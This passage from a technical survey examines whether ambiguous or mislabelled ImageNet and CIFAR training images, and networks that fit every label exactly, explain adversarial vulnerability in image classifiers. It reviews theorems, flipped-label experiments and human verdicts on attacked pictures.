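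Even with plenty of similar pictures, a network can miss the Bayes-optimal rule by fitting each hard label exactly. Because no two photographs of the desk are identical, a large enough network can give "desk" a probability near one on one photograph and "mouse" a probability near one on another. Its training loss then falls below 0.673, which is possible only because it has learned the labels of individual pictures. A simple example of such a rule is to copy the label of the nearest training picture. On new desk pictures, this rule predicts "mouse" 40% of the time and disagrees with the recorded label 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 48% of the time, compared with 40% for the Bayes-optimal rule.

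Fitting every label exactly need not reduce accuracy that much. *Overfitting or perfect fitting?* (2018) analyses rules that do this and still agree with the Bayes-optimal classifier almost everywhere, except in a small region around each "incorrectly labeled" training example. The paper counts a label as incorrect when it differs from the Bayes-optimal answer, so every desk picture labeled "mouse" would count as incorrectly labeled, even though "mouse" is a valid label for it.

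Beyer and colleagues found signs that long training on ImageNet's labels reduces accuracy. They trained a ResNet-50 for different numbers of epochs, or passes through the training set. Increasing the training from 270 to 900 epochs lowered its accuracy on the original labels from 76.9% to 75.9%, and on their reassessed labels from 82.9% to 81.6%. When they first removed the tenth of training images whose labels contradicted another model's prediction, the drop on the reassessed labels shrank from 1.3 to 0.4 points. This filter removed both plain errors and valid but less common labels, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. It also tested only unaltered images, not adversarial ones.

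Softmax probabilities must sum to one, so "desk" and "mouse" can't both have a high probability, even though both objects are in the picture. If a picture has five valid labels, all equally common, the ideal softmax output is 0.2 for each. The alternative is a separate yes-or-no output for each class, known as a sigmoid, s_c = 1 / (1 + exp(−z_c)). These outputs don't have to sum to one, so "desk" and "mouse" can both have high values.

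Changing the outputs is not enough if the labels stay the same. With one recorded label per picture, the training target for "mouse" is "yes" on 40% of the desk pictures and "no" on the other 60%. The average loss for that output is −0.4 log s_mouse − 0.6 log(1 − s_mouse), which is lowest at 0.4, as with the softmax. Both outputs would approach one only if the dataset listed every valid label. An attacker who raised "mouse" above "desk" would then achieve little, since the network would still report both. To hide the desk, the attacker would have to push the "desk" output below one half.

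Beyer and colleagues also trained networks on ImageNet's single labels with sigmoid outputs instead of softmax. At 270 epochs, the ResNet-50 gained 0.9 points on the original labels and 1.0 on the reassessed ones. Because the two losses have the same ideal probabilities, the gain must come from how training proceeds on limited data. The larger ResNet-152 gained less, 0.4 and 0.5 points, and long training still lowered the accuracy of both networks.

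### A short step from "desk" to "mouse"

An ambiguous image can be easy to attack even when the classifier has learned the right distribution. An attacker who wants to turn "desk" into "mouse" has to close the gap between the two logits, g(x) = z_desk − z_mouse. The softmax denominators cancel, so this gap equals log(q_desk / q_mouse). For the ideal classifier, the gap is log(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41, on the ambiguous image and log 99, or about 4.6, on a clear image whose labels split 99 to 1.

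Suppose the gap changes roughly in a straight line within the perturbation budget. An L∞ attack that moves every pixel value by ε in the worst direction then lowers the gap by ε times the sum of the absolute values of its gradient. The change needed to flip the answer is

ε ≈ g(x) / ‖∇ₓ g(x)‖₁

If the slope is the same for both pictures, the ambiguous desk picture flips at about an eleventh of the perturbation needed to flip the clear one. If the clear picture needs a change of 4/255 per pixel value, the desk picture needs about a third of one brightness step. The new answer, "mouse", is also valid. The attack counts as a success under the usual definition only because the dataset happened to record "desk", and it can succeed even if the classifier's probabilities for the original picture are correct.

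The slopes may differ. An invisible change to the pixels probably doesn't affect how often the dataset would label such a picture "desk". If the classifier's probabilities followed the label distribution for altered pictures too, they would stay near 0.6 and 0.4 and the answer would rarely flip. But Bayes-optimality only constrains a classifier on inputs that can occur naturally, and an attacker's picture may not be one of them. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows that when each input has a true class, a Bayes-optimal classifier has no adversarial examples if the data cover every possible input, but can have them if the data leave gaps. Photographs leave enormous gaps, since almost any list of 150,528 random pixel values looks like static. The textbook also shows that a classifier with wrong answers on the data need not have adversarial examples. So in general,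 departing from the Bayes-optimal rule is neither necessary nor sufficient for being open to attack.

A large logit gap on an ambiguous training image doesn't guarantee safety, because fitting the labels exactly changes the gap's slope as well as its size. If a network gives one desk picture a gap of +4.6 and a near-copy a gap of −4.6, both pictures look as secure as a clear one. But the gap has to fall by 9.2 over the short distance between them, so its slope must be steep somewhere along the way.

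Small ideal margins can explain only some adversarial label flips. If a class that plainly doesn't belong in the picture, such as "strawberry", has a probability of 0.00001, the ideal margin between "desk" and "strawberry" (the difference in their log-probabilities) is 11.5 when "desk" has a probability of 0.99 and 11.0 when it has 0.6. Sharing probability with "mouse" therefore shrinks the margin by only about 4%. If an attacker can make the classifier label a desk "strawberry" with an invisible change, the split between "desk" and "mouse" explains almost none of that vulnerability.

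### Better than guessing

In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues compared models with a baseline that names one of the image's objects at random. The models predicted the dataset's label much more often than the baseline did, even on the 650 images where most annotators had chosen a different main object. A classifier that had learned only which objects are present could do no better than the baseline.

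Beyer and colleagues ran a similar comparison on 253 classes that often appear in the same images as other classes. Their baseline picks one of an image's reassessed labels at random. On "desktop computer", where most images also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, the baseline matches the recorded label 29.9% of the time. Noisy Student, one of the best models of 2020, scored 71.1%, and the much older VGG-16 scored 60.0%. On "muzzle", however, VGG-16 scored 55.0%, below the baseline's 73.8%, while Noisy Student scored 100%.

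Both teams conclude that the models exploit peculiarities of the dataset, and Tsipras and colleagues add that people don't notice the features involved. Their main example is the class "pickelhaube", where annotators usually name the military uniform as the main object but models still name the helmet. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that the models have learned that pickelhaube pictures often include uniforms, while uniform pictures seldom include a pickelhaube.

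A made-up calculation shows how much this could help. Suppose the two classes have equally many pictures, 80% of the pickelhaube pictures show a uniform, and 2% of the uniform pictures show a pickelhaube. Among pictures with both objects, those recorded as "pickelhaube" then outnumber those recorded as "uniform" by 80 to 2. The Bayes-optimal answer for these pictures is "pickelhaube", which matches the recorded label about 98% of the time. A model that gives this answer has learned the recorded distribution better than the annotators, who were asked a different question and could not know the search queries.

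The finding therefore fits poorly with the argument from ambiguous labels. It shows models departing from people's choice of main object, but towards the Bayes-optimal rule for the labels they were given. It also doesn't show that the models rely on features people can't see. Anyone can see the helmet, but people don't know the dataset's statistics. A random baseline is also easy to beat without such features, because a search for "desktop computer" tends to return pictures that someone framed around the computer. The two studies did not isolate which features the models use, so some of them may be the fragile patterns that the literature calls non-robust features.

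Models also learn a dataset's systematic labeling errors, as the 2026 reannotations showed. Among the thirteen models that Kisel and colleagues compared in March 2026, EVA-02 ranked first overall but twelfth on images whose only valid label differs from the recorded one. These images are mislabeled rather than ambiguous, but they show the effect most clearly because a model that reproduces the recorded label misidentifies the object.

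### Do models disagree on ambiguous images?

If conflicting labels caused each classifier to make different errors, classifiers should disagree most on ambiguous images. Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) tested this idea in *Trivial or Impossible*. They compared eleven very different models on ImageNet's validation set. On 46.0% of the images, almost all the models were right, and on 11.5%, almost all were wrong. The remaining 42.5%, called "in-betweens" in the paper, account for the differences between models.

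Meding and colleagues then looked for signs of ambiguity among the in-betweens in two existing sets of human answers. In the first, from the label-error project of Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, crowd workers had reviewed suspicious labels. At least one worker had disagreed with the others on about 9% of the in-betweens, compared with 8.8% of all validation images. In the second, from a controlled laboratory experiment, four observers had classified pictures that included 607 in-betweens, and all four gave the same answer on 513 of those (85%). Meding and colleagues conclude that ambiguity affects only a minor fraction of the images on which models differ.

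The evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest. The crowd workers saw only flagged images, so every unflagged image counts as unambiguous by default. Observers may agree on one label when others are valid. For example, four people may all answer "desk" because the desk fills the frame, even though "mouse" is valid too. The result also depends on the choice of classes, since people who agree on "dog" may disagree about the breed. The 85% figure does show that people usually share a first choice on these images, so images that nobody can name can't fully explain why the models disagree.

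A second experiment in the same paper found that models were less accurate on cluttered images. Eight people judged how many categories of object each of 300 images contained and whether one category was the main one. Models averaged 64% accuracy on images with a clear main category, 44% where the observers answered "maybe" and 37% where there was none. The correlation between the number of categories and accuracy was −0.37, so the number of categories accounts for about 14% of the variation in accuracy. These scores count only the recorded label as correct, so some of the lost accuracy must come from models that named another valid object.

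Models can also agree because they make the same errors, rather than because the labels are clear. Most of them learned from ImageNet's recorded labels, and if those labels cause errors, different models may make the same ones. The comparison could detect only errors that differ between models.

### When any valid label counts

Much of this supposed harm disappears if any valid label counts as correct. Write V(x) for the set of valid labels of an image. The error of a classifier f is then

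error = Pr over x [ f(x) is not in V(x) ]

Many rules always name a valid object, and all of them have zero error. A classifier that learned to answer "mouse" from an unlucky sample of 25 desk pictures has no more error than one that learned to answer "desk".

When any valid label counts as correct, classifiers do about as well on ambiguous images as on others. Tsipras and colleagues found that models were more than ten percentage points less accurate on images with several objects when only the recorded label counted, but that the difference almost vanished when the label of any object in the image counted. With the 2026 labels from Volkov and colleagues, EVA-02 is right on 91.5% of images with one valid label and 91.1% of images with several, and GPT-5.4 is right on 77.9% and 77.2%. These similar scores do not prove that the two kinds of image are equally easy to recognise, because a model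 has more ways to be right when several labels are valid. They do suggest that models rarely respond to ambiguity by naming something that isn't there.

Also, some answers that are correct under the usual standard are wrong under the looser one. Most of ImageNet's "black-footed ferret" pictures show domestic ferrets. For such a picture, the Bayes-optimal answer under the recorded labels may well be "black-footed ferret", even though an expert would reject it.

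More than one rule can be Bayes-optimal, even when error is measured only on unaltered pictures. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) notes that several rules can tie when classes are equally probable. If the dataset recorded pictures of a laptop as "laptop" and "notebook" equally often, a rule that always answered "laptop" would be optimal, and so would one that switched between the two names at every change in brightness. Both rules have the same error on unaltered pictures, but an attacker could change the second rule's answer by altering the brightness.

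*Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) notes that the best classifier under attack may differ considerably from the Bayes-optimal one. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) proves that minimising one form of the adversarial training objective yields Bayes-optimal classifiers if some Bayes-optimal classifier satisfies a margin condition. In essence, that classifier's answer must stay the same within the attack budget around each input. Without this condition, the result need not be Bayes-optimal. The condition is most likely to fail on ambiguous images, because small details of the picture can change the most probable label. When it fails, a classifier may have to give up some accuracy on the recorded labels to resist attack.

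If any valid label counts as correct, a change in prediction from "desk" to "mouse" is not an error when the picture shows both, and neither is fitting the label "mouse" to that picture. Fitting a label exactly is then harmful only if the label is invalid for the picture or for pictures close to it.

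## How fitting wrong labels creates adversarial examples

A network that fits every training label also fits the wrong ones. Each wrong label creates a region where the network misclassifies images, and an attacker can move nearby images into it. Theorems show that this must happen once the training set is large enough, and experiments with deliberately flipped labels show it happening with much smaller ones. But people's labelling mistakes do less damage than random flips, and none of this work isolates the effect of ambiguous images.

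### A small region around each wrong label

In *Overfitting or perfect fitting?*, Mikhail Belkin, Daniel Hsu and Partha Mitra analyse label-fitting rules, including one that joins neighbouring training points into triangles, or the equivalent shapes in higher dimensions. Each corner has the value 0 or 1, depending on its recorded class, and the value changes linearly between corners. The rule predicts class 1 wherever the value is above one half.

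Suppose that the true class is 0 throughout a triangle, but one corner is mislabeled 1. The linearly interpolated value exceeds one half only in a smaller triangle at that corner, with half the side length and a quarter of the area. In d dimensions, the wrong region still reaches halfway along every edge from that corner, but it fills only 1/2^d of the volume, which is less than a thousandth in ten dimensions and about a millionth in twenty. A random test point almost never lands there, so average accuracy barely suffers, but an attacker can deliberately move an input toward the corner.

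The distance an attacker must move an input depends on how closely the training points are packed. The paper's theorem on adversarial examples applies to any classifier that fits every training label and approaches the Bayes-optimal classifier as the training set grows, provided both classes have some probability at every input. For any distance, however small, enough training data makes it almost certain that every possible input lies within that distance of a point where the classifier disagrees with the Bayes-optimal answer. The total probability of these points of disagreement shrinks towards zero as the training set grows.

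Belkin, Hsu and Mitra call the region around each wrong label a "basin of attraction". They point out that these basins would explain why neural networks withstand random changes to an image but not targeted ones. Their theorem doesn't specify how large the training set must be for the effect to appear.

### Two theorems with numbers

Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues (2021), in *How Benign is Benign Overfitting?*, proved a version that holds for any classifier that fits all the training labels, including one far from Bayes-optimal. The proof assumes that every input has one true class and that each training label is independently wrong with probability η, the noise rate.

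The theorem uses balls, each of which contains all the images within a distance of ε/2 from some central image, where ε is the perturbation budget. Any two images in the same ball are therefore within the budget of each other. Suppose that K such balls together contain at least a share c₁ of the data, that each ball contains at least a share c₂/K, and that no ball contains images from two true classes. If the number of training images m satisfies

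m ≥ (K / (η c₂)) · log(K/δ)

then the adversarial risk is at least c₁, with probability at least 1 − δ. With that many images, every ball is likely to contain at least one with a wrong label. The classifier reproduces the wrong label, and every other image in the ball is within the attacker's reach of it.

Paleka and Sanyal doubt that real data meet these conditions. On CIFAR-10, they found that images from different classes are about as close to each other as images from the same class. Balls wide enough to hold many images would therefore probably mix classes. Their own theorem, from 2022, doesn't need pure balls or a minimum share in each ball. Let C be any closed and bounded part of the space of images, and μ(C) the probability that an image falls in it. The covering number N is the smallest number of balls of radius ε/2 that together cover C. If

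m ≥ (8N / (μ(C) η)) · log(2N/δ)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits all the labels has

adversarial risk ≥ μ(C)/4

The proof for two classes has five steps.

1. One true class, say class 0, accounts for at least half of the probability in C. With high probability, at least μ(C)m/4 training images belong to this part.
2. Discard every ball that holds less than 1/(2N) of this part. There are at most N balls, so the discarded ones hold less than half of it between them, and the remaining balls hold at least half.
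3. A class-0 training image from C lands in a given remaining ball and has a wrong label with probability at least η/(2N). The chance that no image does so is at most (1 − η/(2N))^(μ(C)m/4), which is at most exp(−μ(C)mη/(8N)). For the required m, this is no more than δ/(2N).
4. With high probability, then, every remaining ball contains a class-0 image recorded as class 1. The classifier answers "1" for that image, and every other class-0 image in the ball is within ε of it.
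5. The vulnerable images make up at least half of class 0's part of C, which is itself at least half of C. That gives μ(C)/4.

Suppose 100 balls cover all the data (N = 100 and μ(C) = 1), 5% of the labels are wrong (η = 0.05), and δ = 0.05. Then 8N/η is 16,000 and log(2N/δ) is about 8.29, so the theorem needs about 133,000 training images. About 33,000 of them count in the first step. Each has a chance of at least 0.00025 of landing in a given remaining ball with a wrong label, so the expected number of mislabeled images in each such ball is at least eight. The chance that a particular ball gets none is about 0.00025, or at most 2.5% over all 100 balls. The other 2.5% of δ covers the risk that too few images fall in class 0. At least a quarter of all images are then open to attack, even if the classifier makes almost no errors on unaltered images.

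When its conditions hold, the 2021 theorem can give a stronger guarantee than the 2022 theorem with fewer images. With 100 equally full balls, each containing only one class, it requires about 15,200 images to guarantee that every image is vulnerable. But if the emptiest ball has only a hundredth of an equal share, it requires about 1.5 million, while the 2022 theorem still requires 133,000.

Only the wrong labels that a classifier fits matter in these proofs. If it fits a random half of them, the effective noise rate halves and the required training set doubles. Adversarial training is one method that tends to leave wrong labels unfitted.

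These theorems define adversarial risk by comparing the classifier's answer on the altered image with the true class of the original. Even a perfect classifier therefore counts as wrong if an attack changes the true class. To avoid this, *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro, 2025) defines an error measure that counts only attacks that preserve the true class, and calculates it for simple linear classifiers. The 2022 bound still holds under this stricter measure, because the wrongly labelled image in step 4 itself belongs to class 0.

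### Experiments with flipped labels

Sanyal and colleagues also flipped labels on purpose and measured the effect. Their simplest task used two pictures, a 0 and a 1, from MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits. They made 4,000 training examples by adding random pixel noise to copies of these pictures. They then flipped a share of the labels, trained a four-layer network, and attacked it with 400 steps of PGD at a budget of 64/255.

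The amount of pixel noise determined whether the network could fit the flipped labels. When the noise had a variance of 0.1, the copies were too similar for the network to distinguish the wrongly labelled ones, so it didn't fit their labels, and both test error and adversarial error stayed low. At a variance of 0.5, the network could use the noise to tell the copies apart, and it fitted every label. Test error rose, and adversarial error rose more.

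At a variance of 0.3, the network did not fit the flipped labels when there were few of them, and test error and adversarial error were both zero. Once it began to fit them, adversarial error climbed rapidly while test error stayed very low. This is good evidence that fitting wrong labels causes the adversarial error, since their presence alone did not raise it.

The team then attacked the network at different stages of training. After 20 iterations, the network had fitted the correct labels but not the flipped ones, and attacks produced far fewer adversarial examples than after 160 iterations, when it had fitted both. In a two-dimensional plot of the network's last layer before the output, most adversarial examples lay close to wrongly labelled training examples. For instance, an altered 0 that the network classified as a 1 lay next to 0s labelled as 1s. This fits the theory, but closeness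 in that layer doesn't establish closeness in pixels, because training tends to bring together inputs that share a label.

For more realistic tests, the team used the full MNIST dataset and CIFAR-10. They gave random labels to a varying share of the training images, so about a tenth of those labels were right by chance. They trained a small convolutional network on MNIST and three standard networks, ResNet18, DenseNet121 and VGG19, on CIFAR-10. In every case, adversarial error rose sharply as label noise increased, while test error grew much more slowly.

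Paleka and Sanyal later read from the CIFAR-10 curves for DenseNet121 that adversarial error reached 80% with 10% label noise at a perturbation budget of 0.004, which is about one brightness step. At a budget of 0.001, it took 70% label noise to reach the same error.

These experiments show that adding wrong labels makes a network easier to fool, but not that wrong labels explain why networks trained on ordinary datasets are easy to fool. Sanyal and colleagues write that classifiers are in practice much more vulnerable than fitting wrong labels alone would make them.

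The results may also carry over poorly to ImageNet. Researchers call it benign overfitting when a network fits wrong labels with little loss of test accuracy. *Benign Overfitting in Classification* reports that a ResNet overfits benignly on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet. To explain the difference, the paper analyses networks whose weights do not greatly outnumber the training examples. Fitting wrong labels on ImageNet therefore probably lowers ordinary accuracy as well, which matches the drop that Beyer and colleagues saw after very long training. The contrast between low test error and high adversarial error should then be weaker on ImageNet.

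### Why the theorems predict too little

In the experiments, flipped labels increased adversarial vulnerability with only 50,000 training images, far fewer than the theorems require. An MNIST picture has 784 pixel values, and the number of balls needed to cover all possible pictures grows exponentially with the number of pixels. For a budget of 0.2, Paleka and Sanyal estimate that their theorem would need roughly 10^784 training images. An exact count of the cubes with side 0.2 that fill the space gives 5^784, or about 10^548, which is still an impossible number of images to collect.

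Real digits fill only a tiny part of that space, so a much smaller region C might contain nearly all of them. Paleka and Sanyal tested this idea with the two CIFAR-10 points. If the pictures varied in only k dimensions, the covering number would grow like (1/ε)^k, and an attacker with a quarter of the budget would need 4^k times as much label noise to do the same damage. In the experiment, the attacker needed only seven times as much, which implies a k of about 1.4. That is too low, because CIFAR-10's photographs vary in more than two dimensions.

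The theorem gives a stronger guarantee when the data contain tight clusters. Suppose a fifth of all images fit into a single ball, so N = 1 and μ(C) = 0.2. With 5% noise and δ = 0.05, about 3,000 training images are enough to guarantee an adversarial risk of 5%. But different photographs of the same kind of object usually differ by much more than 4/255 in at least some pixels, so ImageNet probably has few clusters this tight apart from copies of the same picture.

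Paleka and Sanyal also found a case where a classifier fits a huge number of noisy labels and stays robust, so no proof could lower the required number in general. In their example, the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions, and the true class depends on whether the first coordinate exceeds one half. The classifier gives the recorded label at each training point and the true class everywhere else.

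When d is large, almost any two random points on this sphere are about 1.4 apart. An attacker who starts from a random test point with a budget below 1/4 can therefore almost never reach a training point. This holds even with 1.01^d training points, which is about 19 trillion for d = 3,072, the number of pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image. As d grows, the adversarial risk approaches zero, however many labels are wrong.

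### A 2026 result for regression

The same difficulty arises in a recent theorem for regression, where the task is to predict a number instead of a class. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, assume that each recorded value is a smooth function of the input plus random noise, and that an attacker can shift a new input by up to r. They work out how low the worst-case squared error can be for any method that must stay within a set tolerance of every recorded value.

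If the tolerance is wide enough, the error under attack shrinks with more data as fast as it would without the requirement. If the method must fit every value exactly or almost exactly, the error has an extra term. For weak attacks, this term is proportional to n·r^d, where n is the number of training points, r is the attacker's reach and d is the number of input variables. Up to a constant factor, n·r^d is also the average number of training points within that reach. Once r is about n^(−1/d), there is usually at least one training point within reach, and the error no longer shrinks towards zero as n grows. Under slightly stronger attacks, the method does worse than always predicting zero once n is large enough.

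Peng and Yang used simulated data to compare a standard smoothing method with one that fits every training value exactly but is still optimal in theory when there is no attacker. With 80 training points, the smoothing method's error on unaltered inputs was 0.072 and the exact method's was 0.093. When the attacker could shift an input by 0.05 on a scale from −2 to 2, the errors rose to 0.158 and 0.827. When the methods estimated a different curve, with shifts of up to 0.1, increasing the training points from 80 to 300 lowered the smoothing method's error from 0.191 to 0.121 but raised the exact method's from 1.233 to 2.246. The exact method had more noise to fit, which created more spikes in its curve that the attacker could reach.

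They saw the same pattern in a neural network that predicted cars' fuel economy from weight and horsepower. Between the 30th and the 1,000th pass through the training data, its ordinary error rose by 14%, while its error under attack more than doubled, from 1.313 to 3.042. The increase was smaller when the network received all the available information about each car.

The theory predicts this milder effect, because n^(−1/d) rises with the number of inputs. For 300 training points, it is about 0.06 with two inputs and 0.44 with seven. For ImageNet's 1.28 million training images and 150,528 pixel values, it is 0.9999, almost the full range from black to white. These figures leave out constant factors, which the theory does not specify. The ImageNet figure would fall to 4/255, the usual limit on perturbations, only if the photographs varied in just three or four dimensions. Like the theorems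 for classifiers, this one requires far denser data than ImageNet provides.

### How networks spread a wrong label

The classifier on the sphere treats each wrong label as an exception at a single point, but real networks probably don't, which could explain why they are much more vulnerable than the theorems require. A learning method's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some rules over others that fit the same training data.

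Sanyal and colleagues prove that this preference can determine whether noisy labels do any harm. In their example, the inputs lie in short intervals around certain whole numbers, and each interval has one true class. The class depends on whether certain binary digits of the whole number contain an odd or even number of ones. One method can use only such odd-or-even rules, which give all inputs in an interval the same label. It can't fit a few wrong labels within an interval, so it fits the majority, learns the correct rule, and resists any attack that moves an input by less than 1/4.

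Another method can build its rule from any collection of intervals, so it fits every wrong label by cutting out the single point where it occurs. Its test error is also zero, because a new input has zero probability of landing exactly on one of those points. But with enough training data, its adversarial risk is at least 10%, because an attacker can move nearby inputs onto them. Both methods were trained on the same noisy labels, but only the one that could fit them became vulnerable.

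Paleka and Sanyal give an example in which the shape of the region fitted around each wrong label increases adversarial vulnerability. All the data lie on a horizontal line in a plane. A network-like classifier fits each wrong label with a T-shaped region. The stem is so thin that it touches the line only at the training point, and the wide bar sits just above the line. The classifier still labels test points under the bar correctly, but an attacker can change the label of one of these points by moving it slightly upwards into the bar.

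Suppose the line is 100 units long and has ten wrong labels, well away from each other and from the true boundary. If each exception were a single point, an attacker with a budget of 0.1 could exploit only the inputs within 0.1 of an exception, or 2% of the line. If each exception also has a bar just above the line that extends two units to either side, 40% of the line is vulnerable. The classifier still makes no errors on ordinary test points. Attacks that use the bars also produce inputs unlike any in the data, as attacks on photographs often do.

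The same authors ran a tiny experiment with a similar result. They generated 50 points with three coordinates, of which only the first determined the class and the third barely varied. They then flipped 10% of the labels and trained a network with one hidden layer to fit them all. Attacks that left the third coordinate unchanged worked only within small discs around the mislabeled points. Shifting the third coordinate by 0.04 could change the predicted class of almost every point. The pattern appeared in all three runs. This hints at how networks behave, but 50 points in three dimensions are very different from photographs.

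Paleka and Sanyal conjecture that, for networks with one hidden layer, fitting noisy labels guarantees adversarial vulnerability with a realistic amount of data. The number of training examples needed would grow as a power of the number of the network's inputs and hidden units, rather than exponentially. A preference for simple boundaries can also make networks vulnerable, even when all the labels are correct.

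### Human mistakes do less harm

People don't mislabel pictures at random, so Paleka and Sanyal compared human mistakes with random flips. They used labels that other researchers had collected from people for CIFAR-10 and for CIFAR-100, a similar benchmark with 100 classes. In CIFAR-10, each human label was the majority vote of three annotators. About 9% of the human labels differed from the official ones in CIFAR-10, and about 40% in CIFAR-100. Paleka and Sanyal trained a ResNet34 until it fitted all the human labels. They also trained the same design on the official labels and on labels with the same share of random flips, then attacked all the networks with PGD.

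On both benchmarks, the human labels did less harm than the random flips. On CIFAR-10, where the rate of human disagreement was 9%, the network that had fitted the human labels was almost as robust as the one trained on the official labels. The comparison used only one attack, PGD, and one network design.

Another theorem in the paper implies that an attacker who chooses where to put wrong labels would not do much more harm than the same number of random flips. With a somewhat larger training set and twice the perturbation budget, random flips produce at least half the attacker's adversarial risk. The required increase in data grows only with the logarithm of the training set's size. The theorem counts only images within the perturbation budget of a mislabeled training image, so it leaves out any damage from T-shaped regions.

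According to Paleka and Sanyal, human mistakes are mild because people are more likely to mislabel rare kinds of pictures. Many image collections have a long tail, meaning that a few common kinds of pictures make up much of the data and many rare kinds make up the rest.

Suppose that half of all pictures belong to ten common kinds and the other half to a million equally rare kinds, and that all pictures of the same kind are within the perturbation budget of each other. A dataset has 1,000 wrong labels. If they fall at random, about 500 land among the common kinds, roughly 50 in each, and at least half of all pictures become vulnerable. If all 1,000 fall among the rare kinds, they affect at most 1,000 of those kinds, or 0.05% of all pictures. The share of vulnerable pictures can therefore differ by a factor of at least 1,000 at the same noise rate.

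To check whether human labelling mistakes fall in the tail, Paleka and Sanyal used a memorisation score, which measures how much worse a network does on a training picture when that picture is left out of training. A high score means the other training pictures do little to help the network classify it. CIFAR-10 pictures that people had mislabelled had higher average scores than other pictures, as the explanation predicts.

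Another possible reason is that people tend to confuse classes that look alike, so a wrong human label may often fall near an existing boundary between two classes, where attacks succeed anyway. A random flip might instead label a typical frog image "truck", far from any such boundary. The experiment compared only the overall effects of the two kinds of mistake, so its results can't separate these explanations.

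Volkov and colleagues estimate that about 12% of ImageNet's validation labels are wrong, which is close to the 9% in the CIFAR-10 experiment. But ImageNet's errors may have a different effect, because many of them are concentrated in particular classes, such as "black-footed ferret". When most pictures of one kind have the same wrong label, a network learns that label as a general rule rather than as an exception, so the theorems about random flips don't apply.

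### When the conflicting label is valid

The theorems about flipped labels assume that every image has one true class, so they don't directly cover the earlier desk pictures, with their 60–40 split between "desk" and "mouse". The theorem in *Overfitting or perfect fitting?* does cover them, because it requires only that both labels are possible. The proof of the 2022 theorem also works if "wrong" means "different from the most probable label" and η is the lowest probability of such a label anywhere in C. In the worked case with 100 balls, raising η from 5% to 40% would cut the required training set from 133,000 images to about 16,600. By this measure, ambiguity is a much stronger source of vulnerability than ordinary labelling errors.

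But the attacks it guarantees only change "desk" to "mouse" in pictures that show both. Writing V(x) for the set of valid labels, as before, a stricter definition counts only invalid answers:

adversarial risk = Pr over x [ some x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε has f(x′) not in V(x) ]

With this definition, the proof fails at step 4. The classifier's answer for the training picture is "mouse", and that answer is also valid for every picture within the budget, because a change too small to see does not remove the mouse.

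A valid label could still do harm if the network applies it to too many other pictures. For example, if the network fits "mouse" to one desk picture by using something like a T-shaped region, the bar of the T might cover pictures of desks with no mouse. An attacker could then alter a picture that is clearly a "desk" so that the network wrongly labels it "mouse". The experiments with flipped labels can't show whether this happens, because nearly all the flipped labels were wrong.

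The human labels for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come closer to testing the argument from ambiguous labels. Some of the pictures are so small and blurred that an annotator's answer may be as defensible as the official one, and CIFAR-100 has separate classes for trees as similar as maple, oak and willow. If many of the human "mistakes" are valid alternatives, the fact that they did almost no harm on CIFAR-10 counts against the argument. A direct test would train one network on labels drawn at random from each image's valid ones and another on a consistent choice among them, then attack both and count only invalid answers as errors.

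## How much measured vulnerability comes from ambiguous test labels

Ambiguous test labels can make a classifier look more vulnerable than it is, because the usual test counts a switch from "desk" to "mouse" as a successful attack even if the picture shows both. Conflicting training labels may also make the classifier learn a worse rule, but either problem could occur without the other. In the studies where people looked at attacked pictures, they accepted the classifier's new answer or could no longer make out the recorded class in roughly a quarter of successful attacks.

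### Three ways to score the same attack

Suppose an attacker alters the desk picture, whose valid labels are "desk" and "mouse". Whether the attack counts as a success depends on the label the classifier then gives and on the scoring rule.

| Answer after the attack | Only the recorded label counts | Any valid label counts | Attack aimed at "strawberry" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "mouse" | Success | Failure | Failure |
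| "printer" (none in the picture) | Success | Success | Failure |
| "strawberry" | Success | Success | Success |

The first two columns describe untargeted attacks, which only have to change the answer. The last describes a targeted attack, which has to produce one particular class. If the recorded label is valid and the target is not, every success in the last column is also a success in the middle one, and every success in the middle column is one in the first. With perfect attacks, then,

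targeted risk ≤ any-valid-label risk ≤ single-label risk

The difference between the last two terms is the vulnerability that exists only because the dataset leaves out valid labels.

Researchers have used other rules too. On unaltered pictures, *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) counts an answer as correct if human reviewers marked it either correct or unclear. *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* (2020) counts a label change as "semantic damage" only if the new label is different enough from the old one. That rule can excuse a real mistake, such as a switch between two similar dog breeds, and penalise a switch that isn't a mistake, such as "desk" to "mouse".

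Rescoring old attacks is not enough to measure the middle term. An attacker who only has to get away from "desk" will often stop at "mouse", because it is the closest alternative. An attacker who knew that "mouse" would not count would carry on, and would try to raise

max over k not in V(x) of z_k − max over v in V(x) of z_v

above zero, where V(x) is again the set of valid labels. Suppose the classifier gives "desk" a probability of 0.594, "mouse" 0.396 and "printer" 0.01. The logit gap between "desk" and "mouse" is again about 0.41, and the gap between "desk" and "printer" is about 4.1. If both gaps shrink at the same rate, the second attacker needs ten times the change. For a picture that the first attacker can flip with a tenth of the budget, the stricter rule makes no difference. Ambiguity therefore matters most when the budget is small, and matters less and less as the budget grows.

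### People's verdicts on attacked ImageNet pictures

Stock and Cisse (2017), in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, asked people to judge networks' predictions, starting with ordinary mistakes. Five crowd workers saw each misclassified validation image with the class the network had predicted, and said whether that class was relevant to the image. The prediction counted as correct if at least four said yes. Under this rule, the error of a ResNet-101 fell from 22.69% to 9.47%, and that of the smaller ResNet-18 from 31.39% to 17.93%.

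They then attacked the ResNet-101 on pictures from 20 classes, using an untargeted, iterated version of FGSM with up to ten steps of 0.001. The attack cut the network's accuracy from 77.31% to 7.96%. The workers saw the altered pictures and agreed with 22.01% of the network's new answers. In one example, the network changed its answer from "jeep" to "ambulance", and the part of the picture responsible for the new answer included a red cross on the vehicle.

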